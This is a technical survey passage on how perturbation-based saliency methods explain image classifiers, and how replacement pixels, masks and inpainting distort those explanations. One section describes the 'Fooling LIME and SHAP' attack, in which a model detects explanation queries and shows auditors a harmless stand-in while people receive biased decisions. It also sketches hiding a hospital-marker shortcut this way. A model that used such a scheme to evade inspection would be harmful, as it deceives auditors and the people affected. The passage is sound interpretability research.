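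The two lung patches work in the same way. If the patches are equal in size, either one is a smallest sufficient region, while the smallest destroying region consists of both. The table compares this classifier with one that outputs 0.9 if both patches are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Method | Either patch is enough | The classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
| **Occlusion, one patch at a time** | 0 each | 0.8 each |
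| **LIME with equal weights** | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| **Shapley values** | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| **RISE** | 0.9 each, background 0.7 | 0.5 each, background 0.3 |
| **Smallest sufficient region** | A or B | A and B |
| **Smallest destroying region** | A and B | A or B |

The maps in each column differ because each correctly measures a different property of the same classifier. Shapley values and equally weighted LIME give identical maps for the two classifiers, so they cannot show whether one patch alone would have produced the score. The RISE maps also look identical once the software rescales them, because the patches exceed the background by 0.2 for both classifiers.

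When either patch alone is enough for a high score, a smallest sufficient region marks only one of them. Dabkowski and Gal therefore look for a region that keeps the score high when only that region is visible and lowers it when only that region is hidden. For both classifiers in the table, that region is A and B together.

### Optimised masks

Trying every possible region is out of the question, so some methods search for a good mask with gradients. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (fully visible) and adjust all the values together in small steps. This requires the gradient of the score, but no access to particular layers. They set up two versions of the task:

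deletion: minimise λ × (hidden area) + S(masked image)

preservation: minimise λ × (visible area) − S(masked image)

The deletion version looks for a small region whose removal lowers the class score, and the preservation version looks for a small region that is enough to keep the score high. The weight λ penalizes the region's area, and the result depends on it. Suppose each of two lung patches covers 10% of the image and either is enough for a score of 0.9, but hiding both lowers the score to 0.1. The deletion version minimizes λ times the hidden area plus the score. This total is 0.2λ + 0.1 with both patches hidden and 0.9 with nothing hidden. With λ = 3, hiding both gives 0.7, so the best mask hides both patches. With λ = 5, hiding both gives 1.1, so the best mask hides nothing.

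The search can also find masks that exploit quirks of the network, lowering the score without removing the evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's tests, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the classifier no longer recognised the cup. In another, the mask added sharp marks to the sky and left the target object, a pole, in place. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask, penalise rough edges and shift the mask at random by a few pixels during the search. These measures favour smooth blobs, so the shape of the map is partly due to them rather than to the classifier.

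An advantage of such a mask is that anyone can check it by editing the image. Another saliency method had marked the back bumper of a truck as important, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over the bumper, the "truck" score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered the score substantially.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off between area and score. They fix the visible area and search for the best smooth mask of that size:

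m_a = the mask with visible area a that gives the highest score

They do this for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image, then choose the smallest area at which the masked image reaches a set score, usually that of the unmasked image. In the two-patch example, that area is 10%, and the mask shows one patch. The series of masks also shows the order in which evidence accumulates. In 98.45% of the photographs in a large test set, the score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size.

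In principle, no smooth mask smaller than an extremal mask reaches the same score. But the search may miss the best mask, and it tries only six areas. If an area of 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the true minimum may be anywhere between them.

### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

The tool ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, looks for sufficient regions without gradients. Chockler and colleagues treat each pixel as a switch with two positions, original or masked. A set of pixels is a minimal sufficient pixel set if it meets two conditions:

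1. The classifier still returns the original class when only these pixels are visible.
2. No smaller set contained within it also does so.

Minimal does not mean smallest. If patch A covers 3% of the image and patch B covers 5%, and either is enough, both are minimal, because removing pixels from either would change the class in this simple example. Finding exact sets is computationally intractable, according to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), so ReX approximates them:

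1. Split the image into four parts and run the classifier on copies in which different combinations of parts are masked.
2. Score each part's "responsibility". As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part that preserves the class by itself gets 1, and if the smallest successful combination has five parts, each of them gets 1/5.
3. Split the parts with high responsibility again and repeat until they are small enough. ReX can run this from several initial partitions.
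4. Start from a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

Each patch gets a responsibility of 1 if either patch alone is enough and ½ if the classifier needs both, so responsibility, unlike Shapley values, distinguishes the two cases. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, the final sets covered 3 to 5% of the image on average, less than the sets from the other black-box tools. The set for one ladybird covered less than 1%.

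The basic definition requires a sufficient set to preserve the top class, but not its score. In a two-class classifier, a set that lowers the pneumonia score from 0.94 to 0.51 still counts as sufficient. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) therefore also compute sets that retain a given share of the original confidence, up to 90%. They stress that a minimal sufficient set need not make sense to a person.

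A single sufficient set also does not show whether another exists. ReX can instead compute what *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls complete explanations. The classifier predicts the same class when only a complete explanation is visible, and a different class when only that explanation is masked. Complete explanations are usually larger than sufficient sets, and in the two-patch example the complete explanation contains both patches.

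### Query counts and run-to-run variation

Perturbation methods need many more passes through the network than a plain gradient map:

| Method and settings | Passes per map |
|---|---|
| **Occlusion**, 64-pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels | 441 |
| **LIME**, default | 1,000 |
| **RISE**, as tested on two networks | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| **Fong and Vedaldi's masks** | 300, each forward and backward |
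| **Extremal perturbations**, six areas | 9,600, each forward and backward |

The LIME figure is the default given in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which divides each image into 50 superpixels. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. Hardware that classifies 500 images a second can process 1,000 copies in two seconds and 8,000 in 16. The amount of computation ReX needs varies with the image, but its upper bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the number of initial partitions.

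Occlusion gives the same map every time because the square always covers the same positions. LIME and RISE draw random masks, so two runs on the same X-ray and classifier can give different maps. *SAM* (2020) compared LIME maps that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. Their similarity was well below 1.0, the value for identical maps. One measure, which compares outlines, gave high similarity, probably because all the runs shared the same superpixels. Two LIME maps can therefore have similar outlines but assign different importance to the same regions.

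In the two-patch example, the noise in a RISE map depends on the number of masks. With 100 masks, chance typically moves the value of a background region by about 0.09, almost half the gap of 0.2 between patch and background. With 4,000 masks, the typical error is about 0.01. Real images spread the evidence over many regions with smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. Petsiuk and colleagues found noisy maps even with thousands of masks, especially when objects varied in size. Their average test scores hardly changed over three runs, but an average over a whole dataset is weak evidence of how much one patient's map would change. A simple precaution is to run the method several times on the same image and disregard regions that do not reappear.

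### New methods in 2026

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to optimised masks with a method called SEAMS. It searches for a mask that keeps the network's output close to the original, and it adjusts the visible area α during the search:

minimise (output for masked image − original output)² + λα

The user no longer has to test a list of areas, but λ again penalizes area, which brings back the trade-off that extremal perturbations had removed. Computing a mask takes 2,000 steps. The map depends on which output the mask is meant to preserve, which can be a class score or one of the network's internal representations. Trędowicz and colleagues report that the masks are stable across random starts, but a stable mask may still show only one of two sufficient patches. They also found that different networks often rely on different sufficient regions of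 the same photograph, so a map for one product may not apply to another.

Search-based methods rank regions without gradients. A greedy search starts with everything hidden and repeatedly reveals whichever region raises the score most. With 64 regions this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the classifier, and the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a greedy search can also miss regions that matter only in combination. If the classifier needs to see two lung patches together, revealing either one alone doesn't raise the score, so the search may pass over both.

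The TRACE method looks for the best set of a fixed number of regions. It scores random sets of that size, keeps the best ones, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. It can therefore find A and B together if a random set contains both. TRACE returns the best set it has tried, but a better one may exist. A user who wants a full ranking can then run a greedy search starting from this set.

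A third approach does most of the computation during training. Dabkowski and Gal had already trained a second network to produce a mask in a single pass, at more than 100 images a second. At first, this network always marked the most prominent object, whichever class was requested. They corrected this by sometimes requesting a class that was not in the image and rewarding an empty mask. A learned explainer can therefore produce sensible-looking maps that do not explain the score for the requested class.

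*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer to rank pixels so that the classifier's score falls quickly when the top-ranked pixels are removed and rises quickly when they are restored. Ordinary sorting gives no useful gradient for training, because a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the order unchanged. The method instead uses a soft ranking, in which a pixel can belong partly to several ranks. After training, the explainer needs one pass per image, with a few optional correction steps that use the classifier's gradient. But removing and restoring pixels in ranked order is also a standard test of faithfulness, so a good result on that test is weaker evidence for this method than for one that was not trained on it.

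## How the choice of replacement pixels distorts an explanation

Masking methods compare an image's class score before and after a region is removed. A convolutional network applies its filters across the whole pixel grid, so every position must hold a number. Software therefore "removes" a region by replacing its pixel values with new ones.

If the classifier's score falls after pixels are replaced, the classifier may have lost evidence or responded to the new pixels. Masking methods attribute the whole change to lost evidence. On a chest X-ray, no replacement shade is neutral. Black looks like air, white looks like bone, and a grey square over a healthy lung may resemble the haze of pneumonia.

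### Off-distribution images

Most masked images are also off-distribution, meaning unlike the images in the training data. Only a small set of all possible pixel arrays, the data manifold, looks like real images. Training shapes the network's output on that set, but its output elsewhere may be arbitrary.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the results. With a random half of each image covered, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For a photograph of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. They call this systematic shift missingness bias. Filling the squares with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour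 or random noise had much the same effect.

Blurring caused less bias but left some of the content in place. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what most of them showed. A blurred region may therefore still give the classifier evidence, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the classifier ignores that region.

The same bias affects medical classifiers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". A masking method would count those irrelevant patches as evidence for the tumour. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class c on masked and on clean images:

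bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) × ln( p_masked(c) / p_clean(c) )

The value is 0 if masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged. If a classifier calls 50% of clean scans healthy but 80% of masked ones, the value is 0.19. Part of such a shift may be correct, because a random mask sometimes covers the tumour. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

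### The shape and colour of the mask

A plain patch can also reveal what it covers. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses along its exact outline leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much such outlines matter. They covered the main object in each photograph with a mask of exactly its shape and measured the classifier's accuracy. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which covered the same amount of the image but destroyed the outline.

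The broken mask leaves parts of the object visible, so accuracy should be much higher with it than with the intact mask. For sunglasses and obelisks under black or grey masks, the difference was small, which suggests that the intact mask's outline was helping the classifier. Colour probably helped too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Someone unaware of these effects might conclude that the classifier recognises sunglasses mainly from the face around them. The mask's colour can also cause errors. When a black mask covered the bird, the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse".

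The pattern of the mask can even affect accuracy more than the importance of the pixels it covers. As Balasubramanian and Feizi covered more and more of each image with black squares, accuracy averaged 34% when they started with the most important squares and only 18% when they chose squares at random. Covering the most important squares first should lower accuracy more, but scattered squares look more like a maze or a crossword.

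Lindl and colleagues give an example in which both shape and colour may defeat LIME. They explained a photograph of an adhesive bandage with eight fixed replacements:

- black
- the superpixel's own mean colour, which is LIME's default
- the mean colour of the whole image
- the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels
- four medians, taken over the image's border pixels, its border superpixels, the neighbours' mean colours or all the superpixels' mean colours

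None of the eight maps ranked the bandage first. Filling the bandage with its own mean colour removes little of it, because a bandage-coloured patch of the same shape remains. Two findings suggest but do not prove that the bandage should rank first. The gradient was large there, although this shows sensitivity rather than contribution, and a version of LIME that fills removed regions with generated content ranked the bandage first.

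Different replacements also produce different maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. The regions agreed hardly more than random selections would. How a method reveals an image also matters. *DECAF* (You, 2026) changed only that, which raised the total measured response by nearly 80% but barely changed the part that matched the final effect.

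Minimal sufficient pixel sets have the same problem. Chanchal and colleagues show a photograph of an ibex and the sets that a search found using four different mask values. The network, an EfficientNet-V2, labels all four masked images "ibex", but none of the sets contains any part of the animal. The network may rely on the ibex's surroundings as a shortcut, or those pixels may produce "ibex" only in combination with the mask colour, in which case they reveal little about how the network classifies the original photograph. We can't tell which is true from the masked images alone.

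### A biased model with a clean explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the off-distribution problem on purpose. They imagined a company that wants to sell a biased model to customers who will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. The company combines the biased model f with a harmless model ψ and a detector that recognises altered inputs:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

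Real people get the biased decisions. LIME and SHAP query the model almost entirely with altered inputs, so their explanations describe the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues tested this on tables of personal records, not on images. In a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, f predicted the risk of reoffending from race alone, and ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and that of the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. It stopped ranking race first for 84% of defendants when ψ used one invented feature, and for 67% when ψ used two. On real records, the combined model built to fool SHAP agreed with f for only 91% of defendants.

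The attack works only if the detector can tell altered inputs from real ones. That is probably easier with images, because a black square or a flat patch of colour stands out. A dishonest developer could hide a classifier's reliance on a hospital's marker by adding a second classifier that uses the lungs and switching to it whenever the image contains a flat patch. Masking methods would then highlight the lungs. Covering the marker by hand wouldn't expose the fault either, because the cover would trigger the switch.

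### Dropping patches from a transformer

Training the classifier on masked images can reduce accidental missingness bias by making such images familiar. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half the squares blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its explanations may not hold for the one in use. Such training also may not remove the effect of shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a network trained on images with grey patches still seemed to use the outline of sunglasses.

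Another remedy is to switch off the part of the model that processes the hidden region, which requires no replacement pixels. This is simple in a vision transformer, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues add the position of each patch to its token, then delete the tokens of the hidden patches and pass the rest through the network as usual.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, get the same result by masking the attention. A layer computes a raw number sⱼ for each patch j and turns these numbers into attention weights:

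weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the software sets sⱼ to a large negative number in every layer, exp(sⱼ) is practically 0, and no token collects anything from patch j. Suppose three patches have s values of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Masking the first patch raises the weights of the other two to 73% and 27%.

In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer usually kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing. For the flatworm, it returned "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug". Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, because the transformer was also much less affected than the ResNet-50 when both received images with blacked-out squares. Dropping the tokens for the missing parts reduced the bias further.

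The technique can only remove whole patches. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each patch in a typical vision transformer is 2.5 cm wide, so hiding a 1 cm nodule that lies where four patches meet requires removing a 5 cm square. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could still use the shape of the gap.

Dropping patches also leaves an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Covert and colleagues removed random patches from photographs and from X-rays of bones and joints. Predictions stayed close to those for the full image when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. Extra training on randomly masked images largely fixed this. Black patches then worked about as well as attention masking, so the training seems to have mattered more than how the patches were removed. But the extra training changes the classifier, so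 it has the same drawback as retraining.

Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies on their brain-scan transformer, and attention masking did little:

| Remedy | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| **None** (black patches) | 0.170 |
| **Attention masking** | 0.150 |
| **Mean colour instead of black** | 0.097 |
| **Correcting the outputs** | 0.009 |
| **Retraining on masked images** | 0.0007 |

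Their own method, the output correction, leaves the network unchanged and converts its raw class scores z into Wz + b, where W is a small table of numbers and b is a short list. The software chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the clean one, even when the mask covers the tumour and "healthy" might be the right answer. A low bias value therefore shows that the class frequencies have recovered, but not that the classifier now treats a covered tumour as missing.

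### Switching off parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop, and its filters mix neighbouring pixels from the first layer on. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore carry the mask through the network and reapply it at every layer, a method they call layer masking. They fill a narrow strip inside the hidden region with averages of its visible neighbours, because a sudden jump to zero would activate the filters that respond to edges. In the test with randomly chosen squares, average accuracy was 58% with layer masking and 18% with black squares.

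Chanchal and colleagues developed a related method, ConvAD, which applies their Activation-Deactivation idea to convolutional networks. It takes the original image and a mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run a convolutional layer as usual.
2. Slide a filter of the same size over the mask, with equal weights that sum to 1. Each result is the share of visible cells behind one activation. For a 3 × 3 filter with three visible cells, it is 0.33.
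3. Compare each share with a threshold τ. The new mask has 1 where the share is above τ and 0 elsewhere.
4. Multiply the activations by the new mask before the next convolution, which sets those of the hidden region to zero. The software also does this before and after any step that changes the size of the grid, such as pooling.
5. Repeat with the updated mask until the last layer.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that ConvAD leaves the output for an unmasked image unchanged. If every cell of the mask is 1, every share is 1, so the software multiplies activations only by 1. They point out that layer masking has no such guarantee, so the modified network's output can differ from the original's even for an unmasked image. The proof doesn't cover masked images, though. Large blocks of zeros inside the network may differ from its later layers' training inputs as much as black squares differ from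 its first layer's.

ConvAD was tested on three networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2) and three photograph datasets, with 150 images from each dataset. For each image, ConvAD, fixed mask values and layer masking were each used to find a set of pixels sufficient for the network to return its original class. Each set was then pasted onto 100 other backgrounds to measure how often the network still returned that class. ConvAD's sets did 30 to 40% better on average, and were up to 22% better at producing the same class in a different network. No fixed mask value was consistently the best. However, on backgrounds taken from real photographs, only about 20% of ConvAD's strictest sets, which had to retain 90% of the original confidence, kept their class.

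The larger size of ConvAD's sets may explain part of its advantage. For ResNet-50 on one dataset, the strictest sets covered 24% of the image with ConvAD and between 11 and 22% with fixed values. A larger set contains more of the object, so it is more likely to keep its class on a new background. Chanchal and colleagues themselves discount the good transfer results of one variant of layer masking because its sets were so large. ConvAD's lead was clearest for the other two networks, where its sets also exceeded those of every fixed value by a wider margin. However, its sets marked partly different regions, so they weren't just enlarged versions of the others.

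These tests also measure something other than faithfulness. If a network relies on a quirk of its own, its faithful pixel set will probably fail in another network, but a shortcut that both networks have learned will transfer well. In the ibex photograph, ConvAD's set includes part of the animal, which makes the set more plausible but doesn't prove that the network used those pixels.

ConvAD can also leak hidden content. At the border of a mask, a filter combines hidden and visible pixels into one number, and no later step can separate them. With τ = 0, the setting in all the tests, ConvAD keeps every such number, so some hidden content gets through. A higher threshold discards visible content instead. Scattered masks are the worst case. If a mask hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, no 3 × 3 window is fully hidden, so with τ = 0 ConvAD switches nothing off.

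The current version works only for convolutional networks and requires access to their internal layers, so anyone testing a proprietary classifier without that access still has to edit the image.

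## Filling masked regions with generative models

A generative model can fill a masked region with content it predicts from the surrounding pixels, a technique called inpainting. On a chest X-ray, the classifier then receives plausible ribs and lung instead of a black square. If the filling looks real, the filled image should stay close to the classifier's training images.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the goal as an average. The score with a region r hidden should be the mean score over everything that r could plausibly have contained:

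S(I without r) = E[ S(filling and rest of I) ], with fillings drawn from p(r | rest of I)

Here p(r | rest of I) is the probability of each possible content of r, given the visible rest of the image. The importance of r is S(I) minus this average.

In the invented hospital's X-ray, the pneumonia score is 0.94 with the corner marker and 0.08 without it. Suppose that a marker in that corner is 25% likely given the rest of the image. The average score is then 0.25 × 0.94 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.295, so the marker's importance is 0.94 − 0.295 = 0.645.

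Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the software uses a generative model's estimates. Many methods also use only one filling per mask to save time. In this example, a single filling gives a score of either 0.94 or 0.08 rather than 0.295.

### FIDO

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, fills in the pixels that a random mask drops out. It searches for a small region that keeps the class score high while an inpainter redraws everything else:

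1. Give every pixel i a probability θᵢ of staying visible, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw several random masks from these probabilities and inpaint the hidden pixels.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute λ × (visible area) − ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen class.
4. Use gradients to adjust θ so that this quantity falls, and repeat with new masks.

The final θ values are the saliency map. A value near 1 means the search learned to keep the pixel. The search takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

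This is the preservation version of Fong and Vedaldi's task. Chang and colleagues also tried the deletion version, but its maps contained more artefacts. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because any change that raises the score of one of the other 999 classes will lower the score of the chosen class.

They compared six fillings: mean colour, blur, random colours, an average of nearby visible pixels and two trained inpainters. The stronger inpainter was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. On 1,971 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the maps made with the GAN had the smallest share of their area outside the hand-drawn box around the object.

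The size of the highlighted area outside the object's bounding box measures plausibility, although Chang and colleagues treat it as a sign of artefacts. Their map for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, highlights the net around it. If the classifier uses the net to recognise the fish, this part of the map is faithful even though it lies outside the fish.

The GAN did worst of the six fillings on another test with the same kind of boxes. This test draws the smallest box around the whole map and counts an error if that box overlaps too little with the object's box. Over 50,000 photographs, the error rate was 57.0% with the GAN and 46.7% with the average of nearby pixels. Using a fixed box in the centre of every image instead gave 46.9%. The two results are compatible because the GAN's maps are small. A map that covers only a bird's head lies entirely inside the bird's box but fills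 little of it.

### Adding an inpainter to existing methods

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen used a GAN inpainter to fill the masked regions in three older methods: the sliding square, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks. They called the LIME version LIME-G. They changed nothing else in each method, so any difference in the maps comes from the filling.

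In one photograph, the classifier gave a freight car a score of 0.832, but the score fell to 0.003 when LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible. Inpainting was intended to prevent such drops. The greyed LIME samples also showed missingness bias, as the classifier assigned about 20% of them to just three classes. With inpainting, the predicted classes were spread almost evenly.

Grey fill caused a similar problem with the sliding square. Even when the grey square lay completely outside the object's box, it changed the score by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square. Part of the haze around objects in ordinary occlusion maps may therefore come from the grey fill.

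The gains on the box test were smaller. The table gives error rates for 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Usual filling | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| **Sliding square** | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| **LIME** | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| **Simplified optimised mask** | 24.4% | 24.03% |

For the optimised masks, the improvement is about seven photographs. Simplifying Fong and Vedaldi's original method, which had an error rate of 29.35%, had helped far more. All three inpainting versions also did better than their originals on a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the classifier's score.

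To check whether the inpainter removes objects, Agarwal and Nguyen erased the bird from 1,000 photographs and measured how often a classifier still identified the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out and 8.9% with it inpainted, so inpainting removed more evidence than blurring or greying out. Random noise gave the lowest accuracy, 4.4%, but noise also makes the image unrealistic, which can lower accuracy by itself.

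They also found a weakness in FIDO's preservation task. Their inpainter, the same one that Chang and colleagues had used, had learned to fill holes in scenes rather than invent a scene around an object. When they gave it only the bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background. A high score for such an image may come partly from these added parts. FIDO's small maps may therefore reflect both how much of a bird the classifier needs to recognise one and how much the inpainter needs to draw more of it.

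### LILI and mask expansion

Lindl and colleagues continued this work in 2026 with LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), which is LIME with a newer inpainter, LaMa. LaMa can use information from the whole width of the image and fills large holes better. LILI is the version of LIME that ranked the adhesive bandage first after eight fixed replacements had failed to.

LaMa, a better inpainter, caused a new problem because it could redraw the object that the mask was meant to remove. LIME's superpixels rarely follow an object's outline exactly, so a thin rim of the object often stays visible. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask covered nearly all of the fruit, but LaMa redrew the rose hips from the leftover edges, and the classifier's score stayed high.

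LILI therefore expands each mask by a margin of m pixels:

1. Trace the outline of each superpixel.
2. Add every pixel within a square that reaches m pixels in each direction from any point on the outline.
3. For each copy of the image, combine the expanded masks of all the superpixels that LIME has switched off, and inpaint the result.

With a margin of 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the score dropped sharply. The margin also hides a strip of each neighbouring superpixel, which LIME still records as visible, so it can mix up the effects of neighbouring superpixels. On a chest X-ray 35 cm and 512 pixels wide, an 8-pixel margin makes a hidden patch about 1.1 cm wider, more than the width of a small nodule.

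LaMa's fill was consistent with the formula for the average score, because a rose hip is the most probable content of a hole surrounded by rose-hip edges. The better an inpainter estimates p(r | rest of I), the more often it will restore an object that the visible pixels reveal.

To measure realism, Lindl and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance. It feeds two sets of images through a network, records 2,048 activations for each image, and compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the two sets:

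d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower value means that the sets look more alike to the network. They compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 masked copies:

| Filling | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|
| **LaMa inpainting (LILI)** | 6.7 |
| **Mean colour of each superpixel (LIME)** | 30.5 |
| **Older GAN inpainting (LIME-G)** | 56.5 |

The older inpainter scored worse than plain patches of colour, so using a generative model does not by itself make masked images realistic.

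The network that scored realism was an InceptionV3, the same type as the classifier that the maps explained. The score therefore shows that the classifier's internal activations stayed close to normal, but not that the fillings would look real to another network or to a radiologist. The masked copies also came from the same photographs as the real set, so an inpainter that perfectly restored every hidden object would score close to 0 even though it hadn't removed any of them.

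Evidence that LILI's maps are better is limited. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 photographs to the region that the map ranked highest and computed ln(area share) − ln(class score), counting areas below 5% as 5%. Lower values are better, and a crop covering 20% of the image with a class score of 0.9 gets −1.50. LIME averaged −1.63 and LILI −1.82 with a 3-pixel margin, a difference equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same class score. With an 8-pixel margin, LILI averaged −1.69, slightly worse than the older inpainter with the same margin.

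The two teams disagree about whether inpainting makes LIME more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G's maps changed less between random seeds than LIME's. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times per image and measured how well the superpixel rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. Lindl and colleagues used a different classifier and compared only the ten highest-ranked superpixels, which may explain the different result. They suggest that inpainting adds variation because how a superpixel is filled depends on which others are hidden, while LIME always paints a superpixel the same colour.

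### Medical scans and drone photographs

Agarwal and Nguyen list a 2019 extension of Fong and Vedaldi's masks by Uzunova and colleagues, which used variational autoencoders for medical images. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. To fill gaps with such a model, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train an extra encoder that receives only the visible features and predicts which codes the complete input could have had. The decoder then turns a code drawn from this prediction into complete data.

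*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two other medical uses of inpainting. One group removed tumours from scans, using training labels that indicated only whether a whole image was abnormal. Another replaced lesions in tissue images with realistic healthy tissue.

Replacing a lesion with healthy tissue measures something different from averaging the classifier's score over plausible fillings. Suppose an X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.9, which would fall to 0.2 if one hazy patch were clear. With a healthy filling, the patch has an importance of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is how much the score depends on the patch being abnormal. But suppose haze elsewhere in the lungs makes it 60% likely that the hidden patch is hazy too. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the patch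 has an importance of 0.28, which is how much it adds to the score expected from the rest of the X-ray.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues worked with drone photographs of harbour seals in Alaska. They tested a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Their inpainter was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which draws an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Users can describe the image they want in words.

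They edited the 44 test photographs in which the detector had found seals with enough confidence. When the model replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of the photographs, so it relied mainly on the seals. They also moved the seals onto 15 new backgrounds, from deserts to offices. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites, though on beaches it missed them in nearly a third. The software generated each background separately and then pasted in the original seals, which avoids the stray feathers and beaks that appeared in the bird experiment.

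A third edit, replacing the seals with boats, was less successful, as the generative model drew a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs. The detector labelled half of these boats as seals, which suggests that it confuses the two. But in one case, two replacements looked similar, yet one gave no detection and the other gave a detection with a confidence of 0.45. A conclusion drawn from a single filling can therefore depend on details that a person would hardly notice.

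### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a realistic edited version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class. For an X-ray classified as pneumonia, it is a similar X-ray that the classifier labels healthy. The generator may edit any part of the image, so the user does not choose a mask. The saliency map is the absolute difference between the two images at each pixel, |Iᵢ − I′ᵢ|.

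Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, trained two generators on chest X-rays, one to turn healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia and one to do the reverse. The training rewards four things:

- The edited X-ray looks like a real one from the other class.
- Editing it back with the other generator restores the original.
- A generator leaves an image alone if it already belongs to the target class.
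- The classifier assigns the edited image to the target class with high confidence.

The first three come from CycleGAN, an existing method, and Mertes and colleagues added the fourth. For an edit towards "healthy", the penalty is (p_pneumonia − 0)² + (p_healthy − 1)². If the classifier still gives the edited image a pneumonia probability of 0.3, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

With this addition, the CycleGAN's edits changed the classifier's answer for 94.7% of the test images, compared with 37.8% without it. The ordinary CycleGAN had learned how the two groups of X-rays differ, but the classifier relied on only some of those differences or on different ones, so a map made from the ordinary CycleGAN's edits would show how the groups differ more than what the classifier uses.

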